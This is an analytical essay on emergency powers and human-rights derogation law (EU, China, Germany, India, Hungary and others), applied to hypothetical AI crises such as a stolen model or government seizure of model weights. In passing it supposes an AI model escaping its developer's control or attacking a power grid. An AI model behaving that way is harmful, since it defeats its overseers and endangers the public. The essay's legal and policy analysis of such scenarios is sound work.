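The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) has applied since 29 May 2026. The EU adopted it because member states had blocked exports of masks and other supplies to one another in the early weeks of the pandemic. The Council, which represents national governments, can activate an emergency for up to six months on a proposal from the European Commission, and can extend it by up to six months at a time. The European Parliament is informed but has no vote.

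The Act names large-scale cyberattacks among the crises it might cover, but it gives the EU little control over AI. It excludes semiconductors, electricity and defence products. The Commission can ask a company to put an order for scarce goods first, but it must tell the company it can refuse. A company that accepts and then deliberately fails to deliver faces a fine of up to €100,000. These requests cover only goods, so the Commission could ask a manufacturer for servers but not a cloud company for computing time. A separate 2023 law on semiconductors is stronger, since it lets the Commission require some chip factories to fill priority orders.

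The emergency Act restricts national governments more than it restricts companies. During an EU emergency, a member state may not ban exports of listed goods or services to other member states. If the Council listed an AI service that hospitals needed to repair their networks, France could not reserve Mistral's capacity for French hospitals. But France might still invoke national security, which the Act leaves to each country.

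To stop a dangerous model, the Commission would do better to use the EU's AI Act, which lets it require developers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Like the US export controls, this is an ordinary power that doesn't require an emergency, and it is the most useful one for restricting a model.

### China

Chinese law gives the state broad emergency powers. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the Standing Committee of the national legislature can order mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. If the threat is direct and immediate, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start mobilizing without the committee's order and report what they are doing. Organisations and individuals must then hand over property that the state requisitions. The law exempts homes and household necessities, and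 provides for compensation. It also allows special controls over industries such as telecommunications, so it would clearly cover data centres and AI companies, including foreign-owned ones.

The Chinese government would rarely need emergency powers to control AI companies. Companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public already have to follow government rules on content, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can suspend services that break the rules. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law lets the central government approve temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area after a serious incident. Many large companies also have internal Communist Party committees, and Chinese courts answer to the Party. In 2020, China locked down entire cities without declaring a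 state of emergency under its constitution.

If Beijing wanted Moonshot AI to delay publishing the weights of its next Kimi model, an official could probably just tell the company to wait. This makes China faster at restricting its own developers than any of the democracies, which would be an advantage if a model were dangerous. But there would be no emergency declaration that would expire, and the company would have little hope of challenging the instruction in court.

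The table compares the main laws on the five questions.

| Law | Who declares | Who must approve | How long it lasts | What the government may never suspend | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 16 | President, after consulting others | Nobody | No limit | No list of rights; parliament keeps sitting | President; the Constitutional Council only gives an opinion |
| France, 1955 statute | Cabinet | Parliament, after 12 days | As long as parliament's extension allows | No list in the statute | Cabinet or parliament |
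| Germany, state of defence | Bundestag, by two-thirds | Bundesrat | No limit | Human dignity, basic democratic principles, the Constitutional Court's role | Bundestag and Bundesrat |
| South Africa, section 37 | President | National Assembly, after 21 days; 60 per cent from the second extension | Up to 3 months per extension | Dignity, life, freedom from torture and others | National Assembly, by refusing to extend; courts, if it is invalid |
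| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | No declaration; ministers make regulations | Both Houses, within 7 days of receiving them | 30 days, but ministers can make new regulations | Human Rights Act, right to strike | Both Houses together; courts, if the regulations are unlawful |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | Cabinet, after consulting provinces | Both Houses | 30 to 120 days, renewable | The Charter continues to apply | Cabinet or either House; courts, if it is unlawful |
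| EU, 2024 emergency Act | Council, on the Commission's proposal | Nobody else | Up to 6 months, renewable | Fundamental rights under the EU Charter, including the right to strike | Council, on the Commission's proposal |
| China, 2010 mobilization law | Standing Committee of the legislature | Nobody else | No fixed limit | No list of rights; homes and household necessities exempt from requisition | The authorities that ordered it |

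## What do human-rights treaties forbid in an emergency?

A government with enough votes can change its emergency laws during a crisis, but it can't rewrite a treaty by itself. The main human-rights treaties let governments temporarily suspend some duties, which lawyers call derogation. Three treaties have detailed rules for this: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (Article 4), a UN treaty that most countries have joined; the European Convention on Human Rights (Article 15), which covers 46 countries; and the American Convention on Human Rights (Article 27), which covers most of Latin America.

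The two countries with the most capable AI models are largely outside this system. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce it directly in American courts, and it never ratified the American Convention. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The treaties would therefore help Mistral in Paris more than Anthropic in San Francisco.

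Governments can restrict some rights without derogating, because even in normal times the treaties allow limits on privacy, speech and movement for reasons such as public safety. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), judges first ask whether a measure is acceptable on that basis, and consider the derogation only if it isn't.

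### A threat to the life of the nation

The Covenant and the European Convention both require a public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The American Convention refers instead to a threat to a state's independence or security.

The European Court of Human Rights first interpreted this condition in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961). In 1957 the Irish government had held G.R. Lawless, a suspected Irish Republican Army member, for five months without bringing him before a judge. The court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". It accepted that Ireland faced one, because a secret army was using violence, its raids into Northern Ireland were damaging relations with Britain, and attacks were increasing. Irish public institutions were still working more or less normally, so a country evidently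 doesn't have to be near collapse to meet the condition.

The Greek case was the major exception to this leniency. After army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967, they suspended constitutional rights and notified the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the court did. The Commission held that an emergency must be actual or imminent and that ordinary restrictions must be plainly inadequate to deal with it. According to the encyclopedia article *Greek case*, the Commission made the government prove that the emergency existed and decided by ten votes to five that Greece could not rely on Article 15. Greece left the Council of Europe, and the dictatorship lasted until 1974.

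Judges have usually accepted a government's word that an emergency exists. They call this latitude the margin of appreciation, and justify it by saying that national authorities are closer to events than an international court. In 2021, however, the court rejected Armenia's claim that demonstrations after a disputed election had threatened the life of the nation. In both Greece and Armenia, the supposed threat came largely from the government's political opponents, and judges should probably be most suspicious in such cases.

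In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's claim that it faced an emergency after the September 11 attacks. At the time of the claim, Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain, and no other Convention state had derogated over the threat. But the court held that a government doesn't have to "wait for disaster to strike". It also gave weight to the views of the British judges who had seen the secret evidence.

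That reasoning would help a government with credible intelligence that an AI model was about to attack the power grid. It would help much less if the government had only a forecast that next year's models might be uncontrollable. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which independent experts drafted, require an actual or imminent danger and rule out measures based merely on "apprehension of potential danger". The principles are influential but not binding. Following them would make it hard to derogate early enough to prevent some AI disasters, though a government could still use ordinary restrictions.

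### Proclamation, necessity and discrimination

The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), guidance from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, calls this requirement essential to the rule of law. The European Convention doesn't mention proclamation, and in a 1993 case the European court accepted a minister's statement to the House of Commons as sufficient. A government that controlled AI developers through private phone calls would not have officially proclaimed an emergency, so it could hardly rely on a derogation later.

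Every measure must then be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". This limits how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers, so proving there is an emergency doesn't justify everything done during it. The Human Rights Committee's examples include a major industrial accident, which is perhaps the closest to an AI model escaping its developer's control. The committee thinks ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally enough in the cases it lists.

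Lawless also lost on necessity. The court accepted that ordinary trials could not deal with the IRA, because its secrecy and the fear it created made evidence hard to collect. It also found that closing the border would have hurt the whole population. As safeguards, parliament could cancel the detention powers at any time, and a commission that included two judges could order a detainee's release. The government had also promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law, and it released Lawless after he did so.

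More recent cases have made the necessity test more demanding. In 2021 the court held that Turkey's derogation after the 2016 coup attempt could not excuse prosecuting a man for insulting the president, because the government had not shown enough connection between the prosecution and the derogation. The court also applies the test more strictly as the danger declines. This directly counters the ratchet effect, but only if somebody brings a case.

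An emergency measure can also breach a treaty because it discriminates. Britain's 2001 law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if it could not deport them, but British suspects stayed free. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the detention power in 2004, and the European Court of Human Rights later agreed. Some British citizens also posed a serious threat, so the law left much of the danger unaddressed and put the whole burden on foreigners.

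The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar flaw because it covered only foreigners. But losing access to a model is far less serious than losing liberty, and Article 4 of the Covenant does not list nationality among the grounds on which emergency measures may not discriminate.

### Notice, and rights that no emergency suspends

A state that derogates must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, through the secretary-general of the UN, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. It must also report when the derogation ends. Under the Covenant, it must send another notice if it extends the emergency. The Human Rights Committee complains that some states have sent only brief summaries or nothing at all, and that it has sometimes learned of an emergency by accident.

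All three treaties protect four rights in every emergency: the right to life, and freedom from torture, slavery and punishment under a law passed after the act. The right to life does not forbid all killing, and the European Convention makes an exception for lawful acts of war. The treaties differ on which other rights they protect in every emergency.

| Treaty | Must the state proclaim the emergency? | Other rights it may never suspend |
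|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 4 | Yes | Freedom of thought and religion; recognition as a person before the law; no prison for failing to fulfil a contract |
| European Convention, Article 15 | Not in the text | None in the article; later protocols bar a second trial for the same offence and, for states that accept them, the death penalty |
| American Convention, Article 27 | Not in the text | Conscience and religion; legal personality; family, name, nationality and children's rights; taking part in government; the court procedures needed to protect these rights |

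The Human Rights Committee adds guarantees that Article 4 doesn't list. A state may never take hostages, hold people in secret or abandon the presumption of innocence, and detainees must always be able to ask a court whether their detention is lawful. None of these lists includes privacy, free expression or property, the rights that an emergency measure on AI would most obviously affect.

### Which governments actually derogate

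Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss found in *Emergency and Escape* that stable democracies whose courts could overrule the executive were the most likely to derogate from human-rights treaties. They counted 586 derogations by 33 states through 2008, including 264 by Peru and none by the United States. In their statistical sample, covering 1977 to 2007, states experiencing an emergency derogated only about 20 per cent of the time.

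They argue that governments derogate to gain time at home. By derogating, a government signals to voters and judges that its restrictions are necessary, lawful and temporary, and gives them something to hold it to. A government that fears neither voters nor judges has little reason to derogate. Their measure of courts records only whether judges had the formal power to overrule the executive, not whether they dared to use it. Still, the finding suggests that the absence of a derogation is poor evidence that a government is respecting rights.

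Derogating doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, and the treaties seem to work worst in autocracies, where people most need them. In *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, Neumayer (2013) found that autocracies committed more violations during derogations, including of rights they could never lawfully suspend. Democracies showed no significant change.

States derogated from human-rights treaties unusually often during the pandemic. Ten European states derogated from the European Convention in March and April 2020, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022). Nine had withdrawn their derogations by mid-October, but Latvia and Moldova later filed new ones, and Georgia was still sending notices in January 2022. *Pandemic Pass?* lists 23 countries that derogated from the Covenant, and notes that these were not mainly the strong democracies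 that earlier research would have predicted.

Ninety-nine governments declared emergencies in spring 2020, and most gave no notice. On 30 April the Human Rights Committee criticised states that had taken emergency measures without notifying anyone, according to Mondaq's *United Nations Human Rights Committee Does Not Give States a Carte Blanche*. Failing to notify wasn't always a breach, however, because many lockdown rules may have been acceptable as ordinary restrictions.

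Commentators disagree about whether governments should have derogated anyway. Alan Greene argued on Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the European court, that they should have, because a formal emergency can protect the normal legal order. If judges instead approve a lockdown as an ordinary restriction, they may permanently expand what the ordinary rules allow. Others worry that derogation gives governments an excuse for abuse. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that most states did not use derogations to increase abuses, but that protection was weaker in countries where democracy was already eroding. Greene's argument seems stronger for a short AI emergency in a country with working courts.

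### AI surveillance

Suppose criminals have stolen a dangerous model, and a European government orders phone and internet companies to let an AI system read everyone's messages to find the thieves. The right to privacy would apply, but the government could try to justify the search without derogating. In 2021 the European court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if independent bodies authorise and supervise the interception. In 2023 it ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a man who had protested peacefully on the Moscow metro.

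If the government did derogate, its main difficulty would be showing that the surveillance was necessary. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, so investigators could start with data-centre records instead of private messages. The surveillance would also become harder to defend the longer it continued. If it singled out people by religion or ethnic origin, it could also violate the rules against discrimination.

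Unlike the European Convention, the Covenant never allows a state to suspend freedom of thought. A government that used AI to infer people's private beliefs and punished them for those beliefs would violate the Covenant in any emergency. People would also need an effective remedy, which is hard to obtain if they never learn that the government monitored them.

### Shutting off an AI service

An order to shut off a widely used AI service would interfere with the right to free expression, which includes receiving information, so users as well as the developer could bring a complaint. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of three Turkish academics who had lost access to YouTube, because Turkish law did not authorise blocking the whole site.

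A government would have a good case for briefly shutting down an AI model that was helping attackers disable hospitals. The government would need a legal basis and would have to consider narrower measures, such as blocking the model's cybersecurity functions. An order with no end date, like France's block on TikTok in New Caledonia, would be hard to defend.

The right to life could support either cutting off an AI service or keeping it running. Cutting off a service that hospitals relied on might endanger patients, but the treaties also require governments to protect people from known dangers. In 2004 the European court held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people, because officials had been warned and had done too little. By analogy, a government that ignored clear evidence that a model was about to cause deaths might violate the Convention.

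### Taking a company's models

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, and expressly covers companies. Model weights would very likely count as possessions, since the European Court of Human Rights already treats intellectual property as one. A state can take property in the public interest if its law allows this and the taking strikes a fair balance between the interests of the public and the owner, which normally requires compensation. A temporary ban on running a model would be a control on the use of property, for which the state may not have to pay.

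The state may not have to pay full market value either. After Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, former owners complained that they had received far too little. The court upheld the compensation in 1986 and gave parliament wide latitude in calculating it. A European government could therefore probably take a copy of a developer's weights without derogating, and pay less than the developer thought the weights were worth.

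Companies have less protection under the other two treaties. The Covenant contains no general right to property. The American Convention contains one, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2016 that companies themselves don't hold rights under the Convention.

A government that took over an AI model might also need the engineers who understood it. *The European Convention on Human Rights* forbids forced labour, but its definition of forced labour excludes any service required in an emergency "threatening the life or well-being of the community". The state could probably make engineers work for a while during a real AI emergency, though it could not hold them in servitude.

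### Power without an obvious victim

If a European government used an emergency to acquire its country's best AI models and put them under the sole control of the prime minister's office, it might not need to derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights, provided it paid the owners fairly and did not imprison or silence anyone. A person can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights only as the victim of a violation, and it is hard to say who the victim would be.

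Some treaty rules would matter once the government misused the models. The European Convention forbids using a permitted restriction for a hidden purpose, and the European Court of Human Rights has warned governments not to use an emergency as a pretext for limiting political debate. The American Convention protects the right to vote and take part in government even in an emergency. These rules protect people from particular harms but don't limit how much capability one office may hold.

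This is partly a sensible division of labour, since human-rights treaties set minimum standards for how states treat people, constitutions divide power between institutions, and arms-control treaties limit what states may possess. But the drafters of the human-rights treaties did worry about concentrated power. According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, the drafters knew that crises gave governments an excuse to expand their powers and dismantle democratic institutions.

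Waiting for a victim to bring a case is especially risky if AI models could help a government avoid losing elections or obeying courts. Britain began detaining suspects under its 2001 law in December of that year, and the European Court of Human Rights did not rule until February 2009. By then Parliament had replaced the law, because the government had respected the decision of its own judges.

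## How often are emergency powers abused or kept?

Nobody has a complete count of how emergencies end. The available evidence suggests that most governments in working democracies give their emergency powers back, but that a minority of leaders use them to do lasting damage. A government can also abuse a power without keeping it. The United States imprisoned Japanese Americans under an emergency power that it stopped using within about four years. Other powers last for decades without much abuse, such as the US emergency over the 1979 Iran hostage crisis, which is still in force although few Americans would notice it.

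### Weimar Germany

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were needed to restore public order, and suspend seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could make the president revoke any measure. Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used the article more than 130 times, at first mostly against armed uprisings and later against economic crises too, and the republic survived his presidency.

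In Germany, parliament's check on emergency decrees failed in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg imposed it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws while the president issued about sixty emergency decrees. Germans were therefore used to government without parliament when Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

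On 27 February 1933 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended personal liberty, free speech, freedom of assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. It also let the national government take over the powers of the states. The Nazis used the decree to arrest thousands of communists in the days before an election.

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Act needed a two-thirds majority, but the communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber, and only the Social Democrats voted against it.

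The Enabling Act had a sunset clause and would have expired in April 1937. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and their Reichstag renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The Reichstag Fire Decree had no expiry date and lasted until Germany's defeat.

Article 48 was not the only cause of the Weimar Republic's collapse. From July 1932, the Nazis and the communists, who both wanted to abolish the republic, together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag. Any emergency clause would soon have been open to abuse with such a parliament.

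### Japanese American internment

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. The order did not mention any ethnic group, but it let the War Department designate areas and exclude anyone from them. In March, Congress made it a crime to disobey. The army then removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, about two-thirds of them American citizens, from the West Coast and held most of them in ten inland camps.

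The army said it feared sabotage, but J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, thought mass removal unnecessary. The government didn't attempt it in Hawaii, which Japan had attacked. People of Japanese descent were more than a third of the population there, and the islands' economy could not have run without them.

In the spring of 1944, officials told Roosevelt that no military reason remained for excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, but he waited until after the November election to end the exclusion. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Korematsu* that December, when the army was already preparing to let most people go home from January 1945. The last camp closed in March 1946. In 1983 a commission set up by Congress blamed the policy on "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

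Even after the camps closed, a 1950 law authorised the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in a future emergency. No president used the law, and Congress repealed it in 1971 after Japanese Americans campaigned against it. President Gerald Ford did not formally end Roosevelt's order until 1976.

### India, 1975–77

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and cancelled her election to parliament. On the night of 25 June, at her request, the president declared an emergency over "internal disturbance". The cabinet learned of it the next morning. An earlier emergency, declared during India's 1971 war with Pakistan, was still in force.

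The government censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people without trial, including opposition leaders. Officials carried out about eight million sterilisations in a single year, many of them coerced. Parliament, where Gandhi's party had a large majority, approved the emergency and amended the constitution to stop courts reviewing it or the prime minister's election. It also postponed the general election due in 1976.

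Gandhi called an election in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost it in March. Both emergencies ended within days.

The new parliament passed the 44th Amendment in 1978. A government can now declare a national emergency only over war, external aggression or "armed rebellion", and only on the cabinet's written advice. Both houses must approve it within a month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, and must vote again every six months to extend it. A tenth of the lower house's members can force a special sitting, where a simple majority can end the emergency. The government can no longer suspend the protection of life and personal liberty.

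No Indian government has declared a national emergency since. But according to the Israel Democracy Institute, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government has readily used other emergency powers, especially in opposition-governed states. In 2018–2019 it combined emergency measures with a constitutional change to remove the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. The institute also describes a flow of presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The 44th Amendment seems to have prevented another national emergency like Gandhi's, but not the use of other emergency powers.

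### Hungary since 2015

Hungary has had two overlapping kinds of emergency. In September 2015, Viktor Orbán's government created a "state of crisis caused by mass migration" and applied it to several border counties. It has covered the whole country since March 2016.

The second kind, called a state of danger, lets the government override Acts of Parliament by decree. Orbán declared one over the pandemic on 11 March 2020. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that one of his ministers promised it would "end sooner than in most European countries". It ended that June, but the government declared another in November and kept it after lifting most of its pandemic restrictions.

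In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day. *Government by Decree* (Horváth 2026) recounts that the government then renewed the state of danger for up to 180 days at a time, with authorising laws that repeated one another almost word for word. Each of these laws had to pass parliament, where the governing parties held two-thirds of the seats. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human-rights group quoted in eucrim's *Hungary* (2026), concluded that needing parliament's permission did not limit the government in practice.

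Horváth counted 1,081 emergency decrees up to the end of 2024. Of these, 455 departed from existing Acts, and more than a hundred had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) lists later examples, such as a ban on banks removing cash machines and a decree giving the justice minister access to the files of a criminal investigation. The Constitutional Court considered 24 challenges to emergency measures in 2025 and decided none on its merits. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the challenged rule was no longer in force.

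Orbán lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May, because about 160 emergency decrees would otherwise lapse overnight and cause legal chaos. The government refused, and the state of danger ended on 13 May. At its first sitting, on 9 May, the new parliament had voted to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law. Telex reports that these included a cap on fuel prices and a limit on retailers' profit margins. Orbán's majority had made many earlier decrees permanent in the same way.

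The migration emergency is still in force. In September 2026, Magyar's government extended it to 31 December. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) found that the conditions that could justify it did not exist. The emergency lets police force people into Serbia without examining their cases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this was illegal, and in 2024 it fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. Urfi's *Az ENSZ sem érti* (2026) reports that the total had passed €1 billion by September 2026.

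The extension came even though Hungary and the EU were exploring whether letting the temporary migration laws lapse could end the daily fine, as Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) reported that week. Magyar explained, according to infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026), that tens of thousands of people had just tried to enter the Spanish city of Ceuta after a court ruling there, and that even a small legal change could open gaps in the border. He promised a lawful replacement within the remaining weeks. The Helsinki Committee answers that the border fence and the police would stay in place without the emergency. That seems right, but a new prime minister who ended the emergency just before a surge in arrivals would get the blame.

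### Emergencies that ended on time

In December 2010, a walkout by Spanish air traffic controllers closed most of the country's airspace. The government declared a state of alarm and put the controllers under military authority. Flights resumed within about a day. The lower house of parliament extended the state of alarm once, to 15 January 2011, and then it lapsed.

Finland declared an emergency over the pandemic on 16 March 2020 and ended it exactly three months later. A second emergency, declared in March 2021, lasted about eight weeks. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and lawmakers forced him to lift it within hours.

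Emergency powers can do harm even when they end promptly. In October 1970, after separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister, the Canadian government invoked the War Measures Act. The police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants and released most of them without charge. Parliament replaced the emergency regulations with a narrower temporary law in December, and that law expired on schedule in April 1971.

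Other governments end an emergency but keep some of its powers. France's state of emergency after the 2015 Paris attacks ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new law made milder versions of its search and confinement powers permanent.

Long emergencies seem to be the exception, at least in Europe. Horváth found that Ukraine, which had been invaded, and Hungary were the only European countries to keep some kind of emergency in force for most of the five years after the pandemic began.

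### What happens to democracies under an emergency

We can't tell from cases like these how much an emergency raises the risk to a democracy. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tried to measure this by comparing how often democratic institutions declined with and without a state of emergency in sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016. Their 2019 paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The next version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent.

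These percentages describe relative risk. If a democracy had a 4 per cent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would make it 7 per cent, so most democracies under an emergency would still not erode. The change between the two versions suggests that the exact number depends a good deal on the method of analysis, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

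The bigger problem is that emergencies may not cause the democratic decline that follows them. A leader who already wants more power has more reason to declare an emergency, and would probably damage democracy even without one. A war or an economic collapse could also cause both the emergency and the decline. Statistical controls can account for the crisis to some extent, but nobody has data on what a leader privately intended. Lührmann and Rooney accept this in part, comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a sick democracy and can also make it sicker.

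In Turkey, it is hard to separate the effects of emergency rule from the democratic decline that began before it. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government declared an emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 and kept it for two years. In that time, it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, and voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency. But Erdoğan had been putting pressure on journalists and judges for years before the coup attempt. The emergency surely made the purge faster, but it is much less clear that Turkey would have remained a democracy without it.

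Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who built the index of emergency powers, partly avoided the problem in *Emergencies: On the misuse of government powers* (2022) by studying natural disasters, because a leader can't choose when an earthquake happens. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, the opposite of what we would expect if those powers helped governments to respond. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

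Bjørnskov and Voigt didn't expect this result, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possibility is that badly governed countries tend to have both powerful executives and weak buildings. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that broader powers save lives.

During the Covid pandemic, V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that scores countries' political systems, checked emergency measures in 144 countries for violations such as discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on the legislature and missing time limits. According to its *Democracy Report 2021*, most democracies acted responsibly, but nine committed major violations and 23 moderate ones. Among autocracies, 55 committed major or moderate violations. V-Dem found no sign that governments with worse violations had fewer Covid deaths.

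V-Dem's figures cover only how governments behaved early in the pandemic, so they don't show whether those governments later gave up their emergency powers. A pandemic is also harder for a would-be autocrat to exploit than many other crises, because closing shops and schools annoys supporters as well as opponents.

Emergency powers may not be the main way that a crisis harms democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three routes from terrorist attacks to democratic decline: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. If so, studies that track only formal declarations of emergency will miss much of the harm.

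### Higgs and the ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how the US government grew in the twentieth century. Higgs divides a crisis into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its usual rate.
2. The crisis begins and the public demands action, so the government takes on new powers and spends more.
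3. The new powers stay near their peak while the crisis lasts.
4. The crisis ends and the government gives up some of the powers, but not all.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher level than the government would otherwise have reached.

Higgs argues that governments expand further in a crisis than voters would knowingly have chosen because conscription, rationing and price controls hide much of the cost. If a government paid for a war entirely through taxes, people would see what it cost them and might want less of it. In his account, after the crisis, the new agencies and the businesses that benefit from them lobby to keep what they have, and court rulings that approved the measures remain as precedents. People also get used to a larger government, and many conclude that it worked.

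Much of Higgs's evidence concerns laws and agencies that outlived their crisis or came back in the next one. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. Roosevelt used it in March 1933, in peacetime, to close every bank in the country, and Congress developed IEEPA from it in 1977. The War Finance Corporation, which lent money to industry during the First World War, became the model for a much larger lending agency in 1932. In 1943, Congress required employers to withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do.

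Spending is weaker evidence for a ratchet. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. Higgs thought spending was a poor measure because a government can give people orders without spending much. That is reasonable, but it leaves the theory relying on examples, and a historian who looks for surviving powers will tend to find them.

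### Posner and Vermeule's reply

After September 11, some civil libertarians feared that any rights given up in the emergency would never fully return. Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, made four kinds of objection to this idea in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003).

Crises do not always reduce liberty permanently. If they did, Americans should be much less free after two centuries of crises, and they plainly aren't. President Abraham Lincoln detained thousands of people without trial during the Civil War, and the US government jailed critics of the First World War for their speeches, but neither practice became normal afterwards. It is also hard to prove that a power survived because of a crisis, since the government might have acquired it anyway. Sweden, for example, stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world.

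Posner and Vermeule's institutional objection is that proponents of the theory haven't identified what makes it easier for power to grow than to shrink. The legislature that grants a power can repeal it, and voters who demanded action in a panic can demand their freedom back when they calm down.

A similar objection applies to the psychological argument. If people can get used to less freedom during an emergency, they can presumably get used to more freedom afterwards.

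The remaining objection is that a lasting change may be a good one, since a crisis can break a deadlock that had blocked a sensible reform. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule reply to a critic and argue that emergencies change what is politically possible, sometimes for the better. Vermeule (2008) adds that executives do usually gain authority in an emergency, and that what matters is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

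The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because Higgs is mostly concerned with economic control and Posner and Vermeule with civil liberties. The objections defeat the simple claim that every crisis leaves people permanently less free, since internment ended, as did censorship in India. They are weaker against Higgs's narrower claim that laws and agencies survive and make the next intervention easier. The nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation that the Senate found in the 1970s are good evidence for that claim.

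Hungary's experience also helps explain why emergencies last. When Orbán lost power, about 160 decrees depended on the state of danger, so even a prime minister who wanted to end it had to keep many of its rules. Ending the migration emergency was politically riskier than keeping it. Renewing an emergency also took little effort, because the government could copy the previous law.

But Hungary also fits Posner and Vermeule's view that emergency powers recede. Horváth found that emergency decrees made up more than half of all government decrees during the first wave of the pandemic and less than a fifth in most of 2024. The government used the power less as each crisis faded, but kept it available.

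The reply is weakest in assuming that legislators and voters remain able to take a power back. They lost that ability in Weimar Germany, where the government used an emergency to arrest its opponents. A government that does this can keep its emergency powers without a gradual ratchet.

### Why some emergencies end

These cases differ most clearly in whether the people who voted on renewal had any reason to refuse. Spain's government in 2010 had no majority and needed other parties' votes. Orbán had a two-thirds majority, Gandhi had a large majority, and by 1937 Hitler's party was the only legal one.

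Emergency powers are also more likely to end when everyone can see that the crisis is over. Spain's controllers went back to work, and the Second World War ended with a surrender. Migration and terrorism have no such clear end, and the Hungarian government could always point to the "consequences" of a war next door. An emergency over one stolen AI model might end when the police recovered every copy. An emergency over the danger of advanced AI in general would be more like the one over migration, because developers would keep making new models.

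In India and Hungary, fair elections ended emergencies that their parliaments had failed to end, though in Hungary this took six years. Elections can do this only if the emergency powers don't let the government rig the vote or silence its opponents, so what the powers allow matters as well as how long they last.

Finally, emergencies are harder to end when more depends on them. Few people needed the Spanish state of alarm once the planes were flying again. In a crisis, a government might take over an AI model, and hospitals, banks and the armed forces might then come to rely on the government's version. A successor who wanted to return the model would face the same problem Magyar faced in May 2026, but with much more at stake than fuel prices.

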